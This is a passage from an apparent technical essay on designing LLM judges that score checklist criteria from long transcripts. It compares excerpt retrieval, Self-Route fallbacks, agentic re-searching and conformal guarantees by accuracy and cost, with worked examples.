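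Over nine datasets, GPT-4o scored 48.7 with the full text, 32.6 with excerpts and 48.9 with Self-Route, which used 61% as many tokens as always reading everything. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 49.7, 37.3 and 46.4, and Self-Route used 38% as many tokens. GPT-4o declined to answer from the excerpts 43% of the time, compared with 23% for Gemini, so it saved fewer tokens but its score held up better. More excerpts make the first call longer but the second call less frequent. On average, five excerpts used the fewest tokens.

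These were 2024 models, and a later test was less favorable. Chen and colleagues ran Self-Route on LaRA with Qwen3-30B and Qwen3-235B (each with and without reasoning), DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-Max. It scored below full reading in all six cases and below excerpts alone in two. They attribute this to the model accepting partly correct answers without asking for the full text. On a multiple-choice benchmark, which is closer to a yes-or-no checklist, Self-Route did slightly better than full reading in two of the six cases and worse in the other four.

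The method depends on the model recognizing that something is missing. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) tested this on 300 claims by withholding the relevant evidence and supplying only items written for other claims. A 9-billion-parameter judge still gave a verdict on 43 claims, and a 27-billion-parameter judge on 21. These results are encouraging, but irrelevant evidence is easier to recognize than a gap in relevant evidence, as when a judge has only two of the three pack-year turns. In *Cherry-pick Override*, judges listed the evidence on both sides of a claim before deciding, and most still ruled for one side despite listing substantial evidence for the other.

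Asking separately whether the evidence is sufficient may help. *Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?* (2026) includes a prompt for scoring, from 0 to 1, whether the evidence can settle a claim, with decisive support and decisive refutation both scoring 1. Excerpts can rarely show that a student never did a checklist item, so "not enough evidence" should be the normal reply when the excerpts don't contain the action.

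### A fallback worked through

Suppose a judge has to give 1,000 verdicts on criteria that each require one action, using records of 100,000 tokens. The action occurred in 600 cases, and the search misses it in 20% of these. The excerpts therefore contain the action in 480 cases and lack it in 520 (120 misses and 400 real absences).

We assume the judge is right 95% of the time when it has either the full transcript or an excerpt with the action. When the excerpts lack the action, we assume it replies "not enough evidence" 86% of the time, "not met" 10% and "met" 4%. These rates are close to those of the nine-billion-parameter judge when its evidence was withheld. In a pipeline without a fallback, the "not enough evidence" replies also become "not met".

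For prices, Chen and colleagues give $0.028 for reading 100,000 tokens with Qwen3-235B and $0.00076 for an average Self-Route call on excerpts.

The pipeline without a fallback gets 0.95 × 480 = 456 of the found cases right, 0.04 × 120 ≈ 5 of the missed ones by luck, and 0.96 × 400 = 384 of the real absences, for a total of 845.

The judge triggers the fallback to the full transcript in 0.86 × 520 = 447 cases and gets 425 of them right. It is also right in the 456 cases where retrieval found the evidence, in 5 where retrieval missed it and the judge was correct by luck, and in 40 where the evidence was truly absent and the judge marked "not met" without using the fallback. This gives 926 correct verdicts in total.

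| Design | Right out of 1,000 | Full readings | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full transcript every time | 950 | 1,000 | $28.00 |
| Excerpts only | 845 | 0 | $0.76 |
| Excerpts, then full transcript if needed | 926 | 447 | $13.28 |
| The same, but asking only 50% of the time | 892 | 260 | $8.04 |

The fallback recovers about three quarters of the lost accuracy for a little under half the price of always reading everything. Most of its full readings, 344 of the 447, are for students who didn't perform the action, so it costs less for a strong class. If 900 of the 1,000 criteria were met, it would need only 241 full readings and cost about $7.50. The last row assumes that the judge detects a gap only half the time and otherwise usually answers "not met", as might happen when it has only part of the evidence.

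Caching removes most of the fallback's savings. If the 1,000 verdicts come from 50 records with 20 criteria each, reading the full transcript for every verdict costs about $4.06 with caching. The fallback needs about nine full readings per record and costs about $3.27, including the excerpt calls. It would save 79 cents and get 24 more verdicts wrong.

### Judges that go back for more evidence

A judge can search the transcript repeatedly, which is a middle option between retrieving once and reading the whole transcript. The survey by You and colleagues calls this an Agent-as-a-Judge. The judge chooses an action, adds the result to a record of what it has found, and repeats this until it stops and gives a verdict, so its input isn't fixed at the start. The term also covers judges that run code or debate with other judges, but the relevant action here is fetching another part of the transcript.

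In the tobacco interview, such a judge could receive turns 3, 4 and 9, notice that it has no duration to check the total against, and search for "years" or read on from turn 4. Either would lead it to turn 6. An ordinary pipeline can't recover this way. You et al. call this problem "upstream lock-in", where a flawed extraction limits every judgment that follows.

The survey describes several ways to decide when to continue. Some judges answer from what they have and search only if support is weak. Others continue until their answer stops changing or several judges agree. None of these rules shows that the evidence is complete. You and colleagues caution that agreement or stability isn't calibrated confidence. A judge that has missed turn 6 could give the same wrong answer three times. A safer rule for a checklist is to allow a few searches, then read the full transcript if a required part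 is still missing.

You et al. compared five agentic judges with three ordinary reasoning models on tests of choosing the better of two responses, and found no consistent advantage for the agentic judges. On RM-Bench, the best agentic judge scored 83.7 and the best ordinary model 73.9, but the other four agentic judges scored no higher than 66.9. On JudgeBench, the best ordinary model scored 67.7 and the best agentic judge 66.7. These tests supply both responses in full, so they provide little evidence about whether searching a transcript helps. Bi et al. came closer to testing that by comparing a model that fetched its own evidence from long case files with one that received all of it at once.

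Each search adds a call, and the calls must run one after another because each search depends on the result of the previous one. The judge also has more chances to make errors, since it can search for the wrong thing, misread what it finds, or keep a mistake in its record.

### Putting a limit on misses

None of the remedies so far comes with a guarantee about how often the first step will lose something important. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) provides one for a related problem, in which a judge must pick the response people prefer from 5, 10 or 20 candidates. The method's first stage cuts the candidates to a shortlist, and the second picks one from it or declines to choose.

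The researchers set the length of the shortlist with conformal prediction, which uses past cases to limit future errors. They take n cases where the human choice is known and record the judge's rank for that choice. They sort these ranks from smallest to largest and take the one in position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where α is the error rate they will accept and the brackets mean rounding up. That rank is the length of the shortlist. With 199 cases and α = 0.10, the position is 200 × 0.9 = 180. If the 180th rank is 3, the shortlist has three candidates and will contain the human choice at least 90% of the time.

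In the second stage, the judge accepts its top choice only if that choice outscores the next candidate by a set margin. The researchers set the margin on known cases so that, when the right option is on the shortlist, the error rate stays below a second limit, ε. Together, the two stages guarantee agreement of at least (1 − ε)(1 − α) on accepted cases, or 81% if both limits are 10%. The shortlist guarantee assumes only that new cases resemble the known ones, so that all of them could equally well have come in any order. The combined guarantee also assumes that the shortlist is at least as reliable for confident choices as for others, which held in the researchers' tests.

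With ten summaries to choose from, gpt-oss-120b agreed with people 58% of the time when it had to answer every case. Using both stages, it accepted 70% of cases and agreed with people on 89% of those. The rest can go to a stronger model. When Qwen models with 7, 32 and 72 billion parameters ran in sequence, each sending the cases it declined to the next, together they accepted 78% of cases, compared with 64% for the largest alone. The largest made only about a quarter of the accepted decisions.

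This method shortlists candidate answers, of which exactly one is right, so a transcript pipeline would need a different definition of a miss. Annotators would mark the turns needed to judge a criterion, and each interview's rank would be the search position of the lowest-ranked needed turn. For example, if the pack-year criterion needs turns 4, 9 and 6, and the search places them 1st, 2nd and 14th, the interview's rank is 14. With 99 labeled interviews and α = 0.05, k is the 95th smallest of these ranks. A judge sent the top k turns would then receive every needed turn in at least 95% of new interviews where the criterion is met.

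That guarantee would cover only met criteria, because an unmet one has no turns to mark. It would hold only on average across interviews, so it could fail badly for patients who speak unusually. It also wouldn't cover context loss unless the annotators marked every turn that affects the meaning of the others. The formula needs at least 19 labeled interviews for α = 0.05, since with fewer the position is beyond the end of the list. If the search is poor, k could be most of the transcript, which would at least show that the pipeline isn't worth using for that criterion.

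### Choosing a design on a labeled sample

The best design depends on the model, the checklist and the length of the transcripts, so anyone setting up a judge should compare designs on their own material. The main danger is choosing and testing on the same transcripts, which makes the winner look better than it is, as probably happened when Geathers and colleagues picked the best prompt for each item. Li and colleagues avoid this by setting their thresholds on half of the cases and measuring agreement on the other half. A similar procedure would work for a checklist:

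1. Have experts label a set of transcripts, with a second expert scoring some of them to show how much people disagree. Include enough weak performances that each kind of criterion has both met and unmet cases.
2. Divide the set in two by transcript, so that verdicts on the same interview never fall in both parts. If the judge will have to handle new stations, keep each station in one part as well.
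3. Run every design on the first part. For each criterion, record the false fails, the false passes and the cost.
4. Use the single pass as the default, and switch a criterion to another design only if that design is clearly more accurate, or about as accurate and much cheaper.
5. Fix those choices, run the resulting mixture once on the second part, and compare it there with a single pass for everything.

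The fourth step needs more data than a single criterion is likely to provide. Suppose the first part has 40 transcripts and two designs disagree on 10% of verdicts. A single criterion then gives only four disagreements. Even if one design is right on all four, equally good designs would produce a split that lopsided one time in eight. Grouping ten criteria of the same kind gives about 40 disagreements, and equally good designs would produce a split of 27 to 13 or wider only about 4% of the time. Verdicts on the same interview are not fully independent, so a somewhat wider margin is safer.

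The labels are the main expense. Two parts of 40 transcripts each, scored on 20 criteria, require 1,600 expert verdicts, before any second scoring. At the prices in the fallback example, having the model read a full 100,000-token record for each of the 1,600 verdicts would cost about $45 without caching, so there is little reason to leave the single pass out of the comparison.
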